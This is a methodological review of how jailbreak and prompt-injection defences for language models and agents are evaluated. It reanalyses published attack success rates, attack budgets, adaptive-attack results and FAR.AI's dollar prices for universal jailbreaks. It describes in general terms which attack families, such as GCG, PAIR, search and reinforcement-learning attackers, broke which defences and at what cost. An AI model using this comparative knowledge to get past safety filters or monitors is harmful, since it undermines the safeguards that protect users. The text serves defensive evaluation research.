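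*Helpful to a Fault* allows the attack to change between attempts. It tests AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search and file storage, on 176 prompts made from four versions each of 44 harmful tasks. An automated attacker tries up to ten strategies per prompt, each in a conversation of up to ten turns, and stops at the first success. An attempt succeeds only if the agent completes every step of the attacker's plan. Human annotators agreed with 99% of the judge's verdicts that a step was complete, and found that the judge had recognised 94% of the completed steps. In English, the ASR within ten strategies ranged from about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 85% for Qwen3-Next.

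The paper proposes a summary called restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), which is the area under the discovery curve *F*(*s*), the share of prompts broken by strategy *s*:

$$\mathrm{RMJD}(10)=\sum_{s=1}^{10}F(s)$$

RMJD distinguishes the two defences in the report's opening example, which both had an ASR of 60%. If RMJD were calculated from attempts instead of strategies, the defence that failed at the first attempt would score 6.0, and the one that failed at the tenth would score 0.6.

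The main comparison in *Helpful to a Fault* mixes the effect of the attack method with the effect of extra attempts. The paper reports up to 107% more harmful-task completion for its attacker than for single prompts, but the attacker's score is its best result over up to ten strategies. A comparison with X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, is fairer because both attacks had five strategies per prompt. On Qwen3-Next, the paper's attacker scored 67.8 out of 100 for harmful-task completion and X-Teaming scored 27.0. However, X-Teaming was designed for chatbots, not for agents with tools.

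To compare languages, the paper uses a stratified Cox model:

$$h_i(s\mid x)=h_{0i}(s)\,e^{\beta^{\top}x}$$

Each harmful intent *i* has its own baseline hazard, and *x* records the language of the attack, with English as the reference. When an intent breaks in one language, the statistical model compares that language only with others in which the same intent is still unbroken. Differences in difficulty between intents therefore cancel out, which removes a major source of selection bias. Topol's log-rank tests don't remove these differences, because they treat the prompts for each attacked model as separate samples, although all three models received the same 60.

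Five of the 18 hazard ratios, which cover three models in six languages, have 95% intervals that exclude 1. By a rough calculation, only two would remain significant after correction for 18 comparisons: Telugu on Qwen3-Next (0.44 to 0.74) and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash (1.18 to 2.08). The paper concludes that agents, unlike the chatbots in earlier studies, aren't consistently easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data.

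According to the paper, the ratio for Telugu seems to be low mainly because the agent used its multilingual tools imperfectly, so the output didn't fulfil the request and the attack didn't count as a success. The low ratio doesn't mean that Qwen3-Next refused more often, and its score for harmful-task completion was slightly higher in Telugu than in English (74.1 against 72.6). A low ratio can therefore reflect less competent help rather than better resistance.

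The paper reports no check of proportional hazards, although its Telugu results give a reason to make one. The interval for the Telugu hazard ratio has a midpoint of about 0.57. If this ratio held for all ten strategies and every intent were equally difficult, the English ASR of 85% would correspond to about 66% in Telugu, but it was actually 80%. Differences between intents could explain the gap, because they make the pooled curves look more alike than the stratified ratio suggests. The ratio could also have moved towards one as more strategies were tried. Ties complicate the comparison further, because with only ten possible break times an intent will often break at the same strategy in several languages, and a common approximation for ties pulls hazard ratios towards one.

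*Helpful to a Fault* also offers strong evidence that some prompts are persistently harder than others. GPT-5.1's ASR was between 44% and 53% in each of seven languages. If the results were independent across languages, the attacks would have failed in all seven for fewer than 1% of prompts, but they did for 23%. Part of this overlap arises because the attacker used the same strategies in every language.

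The paper presents the combined attack success rate of 77% as the risk from an attacker who can switch languages. Such an attacker also gets up to 70 conversations per prompt instead of ten, so seven separate runs in English would be a useful control for the extra attempts.

The paper also measures how defences affect task-completion scores, with up to five strategies per harmful prompt. On Qwen3-Next, a safety instruction reduced harmful-task completion by 37% on average across languages, and harmless-task completion by about 6%. OpenAI's moderation service reduced harmful-task completion by 10%, and a classifier that screened prompts reduced it by less than 4% in every language. Discovery curves for the defended models would show whether the safety instruction prevented breaks or only delayed them.

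### Wrong answers under pressure

Li and colleagues checked for proportional hazards, with a model's first wrong answer as the event. They asked nine models 700 questions on 39 subjects, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and then challenged the model with up to eight follow-ups such as "Are you sure?". The data cover 36,951 turns. Getting a model to abandon a correct mathematics answer doesn't bypass a safeguard, so the hazards don't apply to jailbreaks.

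The main predictor is how much the user's message differs in meaning from the previous one. A large shift raised the hazard (hazard ratio about 4.7 for GPT-4o). This effect changed over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the basic Cox model and 0.021 in a larger one), but with so many turns, even a small change could produce p-values like these. The paper doesn't show how the ratio changed from turn to turn, so it is unclear how misleading the average of 4.7 is.

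The Cox models predicted so badly that a mistake in calculating the predictions seems more likely than non-proportional hazards. Their average squared error was 0.305 by the third round and about 0.446 by the eighth, whereas a forecast of 50% every time would have an error of 0.25. The baseline hazard in a Cox model can take any shape, so the model should at least reproduce the average survival curve even if its hazard ratios are wrong.

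Li and colleagues also found a lower hazard in conversations whose subject had drifted further in total, and they suggest that models adapt to gradual change. Selection could also explain this, because conversations that survive several large shifts are probably about questions the model knows well. But in the same paper, the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations.

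Topol proposes that a system could refuse more readily as attempts accumulate, and Li and colleagues tested a monitor that could trigger this response. The monitor raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed, and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. In this test, 88 of 140 conversations failed. At the same alert rates, if only one conversation in 100 failed, about 4% of the conversations with an alert would be ones that failed.

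## Experiments in which the attack is adapted to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose an attack to suit each of 12 defences. Most attackers in the repeated-attempt experiments would have behaved the same way whatever defence they faced. Most of the 12 defences had an ASR close to zero in the papers that introduced them, but Nasr and colleagues achieved an ASR above 90% against most of the 12.

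### Twelve defences

Only two of the 12 tests concern jailbreaks. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, failed on 98% of requests. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on known attacks, failed on all of them. The other ten tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. The same statistics apply to both kinds of attack, but the failure rates for prompt injection are weak evidence about how fast a jailbreak defence would fail.

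The attacks came from four families. Gradient methods use the model's internal parameters to adjust a prompt. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts, and here the attacker also received the methods section of the defence's paper. Search methods use a language model to propose variations and build on the most promising ones, for up to 800 queries. The human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring rule instead of beating the defence.

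The table shows results for the search attack on two 2025 models. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. PIGuard is a filter. The paper gives the median number of queries for successful searches only. Leaving out failed searches made Topol's medians misleading, but here every search had the same limit, so the share of scenarios broken within the median number of queries is half the final ASR. This gives another point on the discovery curve.

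| Model and defence | Static ASR | Median queries, successes only | ASR by that median | ASR within 800 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 13 | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 14 | 50% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 20 | 45% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 46 | 36% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 58 | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 74 | 24% | 47% |
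| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 0% | 110 | 36% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 82 | 25% | 49% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't have shown whether any defence helped that model.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a gap of 28 points is too large to be sampling error, although each scenario was searched only once and results vary a lot between searches. PIGuard had the lowest ASR on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

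### What the contrast measures

Testing with a fixed set of attacks estimates how much a defence protects before attackers respond to it, while an adaptive test estimates how much protection is left after attackers with a large budget have responded. The difference between the two attack success rates combines the effects of more attempts, a different method and knowledge of the defence. Knowledge of the defence can raise the success rate by itself. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with full details of it.

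Neither test shows how quickly a defence fails as the attacker makes more queries. Two defences could both have an attack success rate of zero on a fixed attack set and 95% at 800 queries, even if one usually broke by query 20 and the other lasted until query 700.

The paper reports that the search attack usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. Against other defences, its score rose gradually. This difference is a reason to expect the hazard ratio between two such defences to change over time, although these are training scores and don't measure how long each defence took to break.

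Nasr and colleagues say their numbers don't rank the defences. They used the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, and mostly kept the benchmarks from each defence's original paper. They tested whether each defence breaks and explicitly did not study how hard it is to break. The table above is closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same search method, scenarios and query limit for every defence, but the search may still suit some defences better than others.

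In the contest, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, people had many more chances, because a scenario could have several hundred human attackers and only one search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

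The paper also gives the share of submissions that succeeded in each contest challenge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes this average over attempts from the share of goals achieved. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. The contest rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so people kept submitting after their first success, and the higher rate with Spotlighting doesn't mean that it helped the attackers. A survival analysis would ignore submissions made after the first success.

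### Worst-case testing and its critics

The main argument for worst-case testing is that attackers can study a defence before choosing an attack, so its record against older attacks is a poor guide to its security. Nasr and colleagues point to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which small variations on known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. In their view, a defence is not truly secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours.

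The reply is that the resources an attack requires matter, because few attackers will commit so many and every available defence is imperfect. Bayoumi and colleagues, for example, designed their layered defence to increase the resources attackers need rather than to make attacks impossible. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

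A worst-case test is the right way to check a claim that a defence prevents jailbreaks, and most of the 12 defences failed it. It is much less useful to a developer choosing between defences that all fail eventually. When every ASR is close to 100%, the test can't distinguish between the defences, just as the static test couldn't when every ASR was zero. The developer needs to know how many queries or how much money it took to break each one.

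### Smaller retests

Bayoumi and colleagues found that two defences with similar results in a static test can differ widely under adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the static attack success rate was 7.0% for Spotlighting and 8.0% for a self-reminder, which repeats the model's safety obligations after the user's message. With ten adaptive attempts, the rates were 31.3% for Spotlighting and 16.3% for the self-reminder. They also took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed them on Llama with the same defence, where only 7% worked. A fixed attack set collected from other models could therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

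Training can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Peer Pressure* (2026) cites a study that retrained a model against an evolving attacker and cut its ASR on single prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%. When the attack continued over several turns, the ASR only fell from 94.9% to 85.4%. *Peer Pressure* reports a drop from 36.0% to 4.6% for its own defence, but warns against comparing this with the 2.3%, because it placed a filter in front of an unchanged model and the two studies used different judges and test items.

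The largest contrast is in *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3Guard, a filter, flagged 98.2% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench in their original form. An attacker allowed up to 60 queries per prompt got 99.7% of the prompts past the filter, using 2.7 queries on average. The 99.7% counts disguised prompts that the filter passed, and the model behind it might still have refused them.

Their average query count is more informative than a median over successes. One of the weaker attacks they tested succeeded on only 1.5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and averaged 60.0 queries, so failures must count as the full 60. That makes the average an RMST up to 60 queries. It also adds information that the ASR lacks. On GPT-5.5, one reduced version of their own attack succeeded on 81.0% of requests and averaged 28.6 queries, while another succeeded on 84.5% and averaged 39.0. The second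 was slower on average but had succeeded on slightly more requests by the limit, so the two survival curves must cross. The difference in ASR is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in speed is substantial.

### Self-Evolving Defense

All these tests kept the defence fixed during the attack. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that also learns. After each conversation, a judge model decides whether the AI agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule to prevent similar failures. In later conversations, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's prompt. The agent's model never changes, and each test starts with no rules.

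Le and colleagues compared Self-Evolving Defense (SED) with four static defences on HarmBench requests, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. The fixed attacks were ready-made prompts. The two adaptive attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, revised their prompts after seeing the defended agent's replies.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
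| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| DRIFT | 16.6% | 79.7% | 50.7% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| SED | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about two thirds of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but almost none of AutoDAN-Turbo's. The ranking of the defences also depends on which adaptive attacker they face. DRIFT, which was built to stop prompt injection, did best of the static defences against AutoDAN-Turbo and worst against X-Teaming.

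Le and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo with three random seeds and a budget of 50 attempts for each of 320 requests. X-Teaming also had a fixed budget, but the paper doesn't report it, so X-Teaming's results can't be matched to a number of attempts.

SED's lead was much smaller on the other two models. Under X-Teaming on GLM-5.2, its ASR was 8.5%, compared with 10.1% for SafeHarbor. Under AutoDAN-Turbo on Kimi K3, the rates were 10.4% and 12.2%. Chance could explain gaps of this size. Neither attacker was designed with SED's rule memory in mind, so these results don't meet Nasr and colleagues' standard for a worst-case test.

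Le and colleagues also followed AutoDAN-Turbo attempt by attempt on a sequence of 100 requests. The last column below is calculated from their figures and assumes that each unbroken request withstood 50 attempts.

| Defence | Requests broken | Median attempts, broken requests only | RMST up to 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 4 | 5.7 |
| SafeHarbor | 93 | 4 | 10.8 |
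| SED | 10 | 11.5 | 46.1 |

SafeHarbor barely lowered ASR compared with no defence, but it doubled the average number of attempts a request withstood. SED's average does not show that its breaks were concentrated early in the sequence. The first few requests broke while the memory was still empty, and only a few isolated breaks followed.

Another experiment separated the effect of having rules from that of continuing to learn. X-Teaming attacked GLM-5.2 with no defence, with SED, and with a version of SED that stopped learning after 100 requests. The final ASRs were 23.4%, 9.4% and 13.4% respectively, or 75, 30 and 43 breaks if the sequence contained all 320 requests. Most of the benefit therefore came from rules learned in the first 100 requests. The version that kept learning had 13 fewer breaks than the one that stopped, but in a single run this is only borderline evidence that continued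 learning helps.

### Why there is no single hazard

When a defence learns during a test, the hazard depends on when the attack on a request begins as well as on the attempt number. If $M_j$ is the defence's memory when the attack on request *j* starts, then

$$h_j(k)=\Pr(T_j=k\mid T_j\ge k,\ M_j)$$

The memory depends on what happened to earlier requests, so each version of the defence has its own hazard. Pooling the versions can produce a falling hazard even when no single version's hazard falls, because the requests that faced the weakest versions tend to break first. The same selection effect arises when requests differ in difficulty.

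A related problem is that the overall ASR depends on how long the test runs. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) tested another defence that writes rules from its failures, using prompts in batches of 20. On Gemini 3 Flash, the ASR was close to zero after the first batch for all four attack methods. If, for example, six prompts succeed in the first batch and none afterwards, the overall ASR is 30% after 20 prompts, 6% after 100 and 1.2% after 500. A developer could therefore report a lower ASR for the same defence by running the test for longer.

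Each of these sequences used one attack method throughout, so a rule learned from one prompt could cover nearly all the rest. The results are good evidence that the defence recognises repeated methods, but weak evidence of how well it handles attackers who change theirs. The reported overall ASR of 0.1% on Gemini for three of the methods is also puzzling, because a single success among the benchmark's 520 prompts would give 0.2%.

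Standard survival methods also assume that requests break independently of one another, which is false here because one break can produce a rule that protects the next hundred requests. The order of requests therefore matters, and a long sequence can contain much less information than the same number of independent requests. To measure the uncertainty, testers have to repeat the whole sequence several times in different orders, starting each time from an empty memory.

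A defence that learns only between tests is easier to evaluate. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) improved a guard for AI agents on training data and then froze it. The frozen guard reduced the ASR on a fixed set of attacks from 48.2% to 10.4%. Such a guard can have an ordinary survival curve for a specified attacker and set of requests.

### What to record in each round

When a defence changes during testing, a round is best defined as a period in which the defence stays the same. The record of each round should identify the exact version of the defence, including its memory, and the event that triggered the last update. It should also describe the attacker's access, budget and earlier experience of the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) records much of this for one cycle of attack and repair. Its attacker knows the detector's thresholds, has 600 optimisation steps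 per prompt, and succeeds only if a judge labels the output unsafe and the detector misses it.

For every request, testers should record its place in the sequence, the number of attempts, and which attempt succeeded or, if none did, why they stopped. They should also record how often the defence refuses harmless requests, because a defence can lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind. Hu and Hooi's defence wrongly refused 3.6% of safe test prompts with an empty memory and 9.6% after it had learned from all four attack methods.

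If the attacker is changing too, testers should save versions of both the attacker and the defence, and test old versions against new ones. Qi and colleagues did this with a filter that they repeatedly retrained on new attacks. A later attacker got 84% of its prompts past an early version of the filter. On attack types they had kept out of training, the ASR fell from 54% for an early filter to 26% for a late one. It was 49% for a comparison filter trained against an attacker whose stock of strategies never grew, so most of the improvement seems to depend on the attacker gaining new strategies.

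Comparison with a frozen defence can also prevent a false explanation. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that attacks resembling earlier successes worked better than others by 13 to 14 percentage points, whether the defender kept training or stayed frozen. This advantage did not shrink noticeably after the defender's updates. Without the frozen defender, a researcher could have wrongly attributed the advantage to attacker and defender adapting to each other.

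## Experiments that measure the cost of a break

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when one kind of attack uses far more computation per attempt than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran three attacks on a version of the open-weight model Tulu 3 that had no safety training. All three broke every request within ten steps, but the attack that needed the most computation to break half of them used 6.4 times as much as the one that needed the least. They therefore measure effort in computation. FAR.AI measures it in money, and its leaderboard gives a dollar price for a universal jailbreak of each model.

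### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure each attack's compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic, and report it in trillions (TFLOPs). A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* FLOPs to process *L* tokens, the small pieces into which models divide text. JailBroken, the attack that uses the least compute, picks from ready-made templates. PAIR also needs compute for a second model, which revises the prompt after each failure. GCG uses the target's internal parameters and evaluates 128 candidates at every step. The researchers gave each attack up to ten steps for each of 200 HarmBench requests and ran the whole test ten times with different random seeds.

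The risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken so far, *F*, against the average computation spent per request. An attack stops when it succeeds, so a broken request adds no further cost. If *u* is the amount spent on each request that is still unbroken, the average spend is

$$\bar C(u)=\int_0^u S(v)\,dv$$

This is the RMST up to *u*, with computation as the clock. The slope of the curve is also a familiar quantity:

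$$\frac{dF}{d\bar C}=\frac{-S'(u)}{S(u)}=h(u)$$

A straight risk-compute curve therefore means a constant hazard per TFLOP, and a curve that flattens means a falling one.

The first summary of the curve is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute used per request at the step where the attack has broken at least half of them. It is lower than the compute needed to break a typical request, because the average includes requests that broke early. With a constant hazard *h*, the average reaches 0.50/*h* when half the requests have broken, but the median request takes 0.69/*h* to break. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the value as infinite, but it is really censored, since the attack might have reached 50% with more steps.

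### One safety-trained model under three attacks

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. Whether that training helped depends on the attack:

| Attack | ASR within ten steps: original / SafeRL | TFLOPs to 50% risk: original / SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% / 67% | not reached / 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98% / 75% | 31.3 / 44.8 |
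| JailBroken | 86% / 83% | 21.2 / 24.5 |

SafeRL did better against PAIR and slightly better against JailBroken, but much worse against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its training covered attacks in natural language, while GCG finds strings of tokens unlike anything in the training data. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench, where SafeRL raised the ASR from 28% to 63% under GCG and lowered it from 96% to 74% under PAIR. This is only a partial replication, because the two benchmarks share some requests.

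Even against PAIR alone, which model is more robust depends on the budget. The original model was more robust at low budgets, and SafeRL was more robust at higher ones. Ten steps is a very small budget for GCG, which researchers usually run for hundreds. In a longer test, the original model's 36% would probably rise, and the gap might close. Anyone can download either model and run GCG on it, so a developer can't ignore that attack.

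Another problem with the PAIR results is that the judge received the revised prompt and the reply but not the original request. If the revisions make the request less harmful, the judge can count a harmless answer as a success. The paper's example of a PAIR success is a reply about sharing open-source software. The PAIR success rates are therefore probably too high, and the error may differ between the two models.

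Averages over all requests also hide differences between topics. Under the JailBroken attack, reaching 50% risk against SafeRL took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, each TFLOP an attacker spent raised risk more against SafeRL than against the original model.

The judge affects the measured compute as well as the success rates, because Ehghaghi and colleagues count its computation as part of the attack. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute to 50% risk twentyfold under GCG, but only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs under JailBroken. They conclude that larger models gain little protection against attacks that need little compute. But by their formula a reply from the smallest model takes about 0.25 TFLOPs, so even ten replies would take only 2.5. Most of the 8.2 TFLOPs must come from the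 judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size. Without the judge, the compute under JailBroken would rise at least fourteenfold if replies are similar in length, because each reply from the larger model takes 14 times as much computation.

Their conclusion still holds when effort is measured in attempts, where JailBroken's ASR within ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker who rents access to a model and reads the replies themselves would care about the number of attempts and the price, not FLOPs.

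Small differences in compute to 50% risk also need care. Two later training stages of Tulu 3 both had an ASR of 58% under GCG on JailbreakBench, and the paper calls the 11-TFLOP difference in their compute to 50% risk notable. But the two values were 483 and 494 TFLOPs, with margins of error of 24 and 20, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Average efficiency and RMST

Average efficiency, the second summary, is the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the curve's largest value on the compute axis. In other words, it is the average height of the curve:

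$$\mathrm{AE}=\frac{1}{\bar C(L)}\int_0^{\bar C(L)}F\,d\bar C=\frac{\int_0^L F(u)\,S(u)\,du}{\int_0^L S(u)\,du}$$

Here *L* is the most that an attacker may spend on one request. The second form follows because each extra unit of *u* adds only *S*(*u*) to the average spend. Compare the share of the horizon lost to breaks, which comes from RMST:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{RMST}(L)}{L}=\frac{1}{L}\int_0^L F(u)\,du$$

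RMST and average efficiency are both averages of *F*, but RMST weights every part of the horizon equally, while average efficiency weights each part by the share of requests still unbroken. Average efficiency therefore gives little weight to the part of the curve where *F* is highest, because the few requests still unbroken there add little to the average spend. It also divides each model's curve by that model's own maximum average spend instead of a common horizon.

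With a constant hazard, average efficiency works out to exactly half the final ASR, however fast the breaks came. Suppose an attacker can spend up to 50 TFLOPs per request on each of three invented models:

| Model | Final ASR | Maximum average spend | 1 − RMST/*L* | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 1 per TFLOP | 100% | 1.0 TFLOPs | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Hazard of 0.1 per TFLOP | 99% | 9.9 TFLOPs | 0.80 | 0.50 |
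| 60% of requests break at once, the rest never | 60% | 20 TFLOPs | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first two models look the same by average efficiency, although one costs ten times as much to break as the other. The third looks the most exploitable by this measure, although 40% of its requests never break.

The definition gives a pure number between 0 and 1, but the paper reports efficiency in risk per TFLOP, so the published values must include another division by computation. This extra division helps because it restores the difference in speed between models, but it also makes the values nearly redundant with the compute to 50% risk. On HarmBench, 24 combinations of model and attack have a finite compute to 50% risk. In 21 of them, the published efficiency is within 15% of 0.5 divided by that compute, which is the slope the risk-compute curve would have if it were straight.

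The exceptions are the three SafeRL results, where the published efficiency is 21% to 32% lower than this slope. That would fit a hazard that falls once the attack has succeeded on the easier requests. The measure is most useful when an attack never reaches 50%. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% on the version of Tulu 3 that had only supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of its post-training, but PAIR had seven times GCG's efficiency.

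### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues measured the cost of universal jailbreaks for four models in July 2026. Their toolkit combines 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The researchers screened the variants first because testing every one on every request would have cost too much. They tried each variant on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. If it worked on at least four in a domain, they tested it on 24 new requests in that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on the full set of 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

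| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The leaderboard's prices come from the random variants. An expert would pay far less per jailbreak, because 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain of Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert chose all 500 variants in advance and used the same set against every model, so the 77% success rate doesn't reflect any learning during the test.

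The automated judge probably missed some universal jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those errors were spread evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a variant that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The errors are unlikely to be that even, since stronger jailbreaks probably produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Ten expert variants did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses weaken the evidence that Grok 4.5, which had no recorded universal jailbreaks in biology, is safer there.

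An attacker doesn't always need a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Someone who needs one particular answer might get it with a few queries.

These prices are for models from July 2026, and the companies have since released newer ones. Gray Swan's tracker covers some of the newer models but gives no prices.

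### Three prices for Grok 4.5

Timm and colleagues give three prices for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity: $24, $206 and $954. The lowest is their spending on that domain divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found there.

The other two come from a model of an attacker who tries variants in random order and stops at the first that proves universal. To be reasonably sure that a variant clears the 75% threshold, this attacker needs 103 tests. The sample size comes from a standard calculation with a 5% chance of accepting a variant that works exactly 75% of the time and an 80% chance of recognising one that works 85% of the time. The $954 attacker runs all 103 tests on every variant. The $206 attacker first runs eight and drops the variant unless at least four succeed. The expected price is

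$$\text{price}=\bar c\times\bigl[8+95\,\bar s\bigr]\times\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\times\frac{\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf R\,\mathbf w}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of a test, $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the screen, *n* is the number of variants, and $w_v$ is the chance that variant *v* passes both the screen and the full test. The first bracket is the average number of tests per variant. The next factor is the expected number of variants tried. For the attacker who doesn't screen, the bracket is 103. The gap between $954 and $206 implies that about 15% of variants passed the screen.

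The last factor corrects for near-duplicates. The matrix **R** contains the overlap between every pair of variants, which is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either. Blocks common to all the variants don't count. For ten equally good jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have nothing in common, 3.25 if each pair has an overlap of one quarter, and 10 if they are identical. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

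That argument doesn't work for an attacker who picks variants at random, because the chance of picking a successful one depends on how many succeed, not on how alike they are. Suppose all 1,000 variants worked and each pair had an overlap of 0.1. The first attempt would succeed, but the correction would multiply the expected price by 101. The correction would make more sense for the calendar clock, because a single patch could remove ten versions of one idea but not ten separate ideas. Near-duplicates also make the estimated share of variants that succeed less certain, but they don't lower it.

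The choice of price changes which domain looks weakest:

| Domain | Grok 4.5: with screening / without | Gemini 3.1 Pro: with screening / without |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 / $719 | $307 / $3,300 |
| Biological | >$14,200 / >$14,200 | >$14,200 / >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 / $838 | $393 / $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 / $925 | $316 / $1,900 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 / $954 | $581 / $6,200 |

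Cybersecurity is the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok by average spend, but by both other prices it is the most expensive of the four domains in which a random variant succeeded. The near-duplicate correction could explain this reversal if Grok's cybersecurity jailbreaks were especially alike. The formula's discount for borderline variants could also explain it. Under that discount, a variant that worked on exactly 75% of requests counts as only about a third of a jailbreak.

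For an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit and no particular expertise, $24 is probably the best of the three estimates. When the attacker tries variants in random order, the average spend per success also reasonably estimates the expected spend up to the first success. The $24 excludes the work of building the toolkit and any cost of being banned along the way.

Each modelled price includes the cost of the tests that confirm a jailbreak. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, raising the universality threshold lowers the price because the formula then requires fewer of these tests, even though a stricter threshold should make a jailbreak harder to find. An attacker who accepts a jailbreak that seems to work would pay less than either modelled price.

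The overall price of $58 for Grok is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, according to the technical report. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates this by describing $58 as enough for an attack that works across every domain tested, since no random variant was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

### The entries marked ">$14.2k"

When no variant succeeds, the estimated success share is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace it with a lower bound based on the rule of three. If a share *p* of the pool is universal, *n* random variants will all fail only 5% of the time when

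$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 variants all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of variants that would succeed is about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 334 variants on average to find a universal jailbreak.

This bound still allows for over 300,000 jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of a pool of more than 100 million. The bound is also much looser for any one type of attack. The random variants were spread about evenly over 23 core strategies, or about 43 each, and no success in 43 draws only limits a strategy's success rate to at most about 7%. An attacker who concentrated on the right strategy could therefore succeed much sooner than the overall bound implies.

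The published lower bound of $14,200 is hard to reproduce from the formula. It is the same with and without screening, and the same for every model, although the models' prices per test differ. If nearly every variant fails the screen, an attacker who screens runs about eight tests per variant instead of 103, so the bound should be about a thirteenth as high, or $1,100. The sensitivity analysis has the same problem, because varying the screen from zero to 30 tests moves the bound only between $13,900 and $14,200, as if nearly every variant passed.

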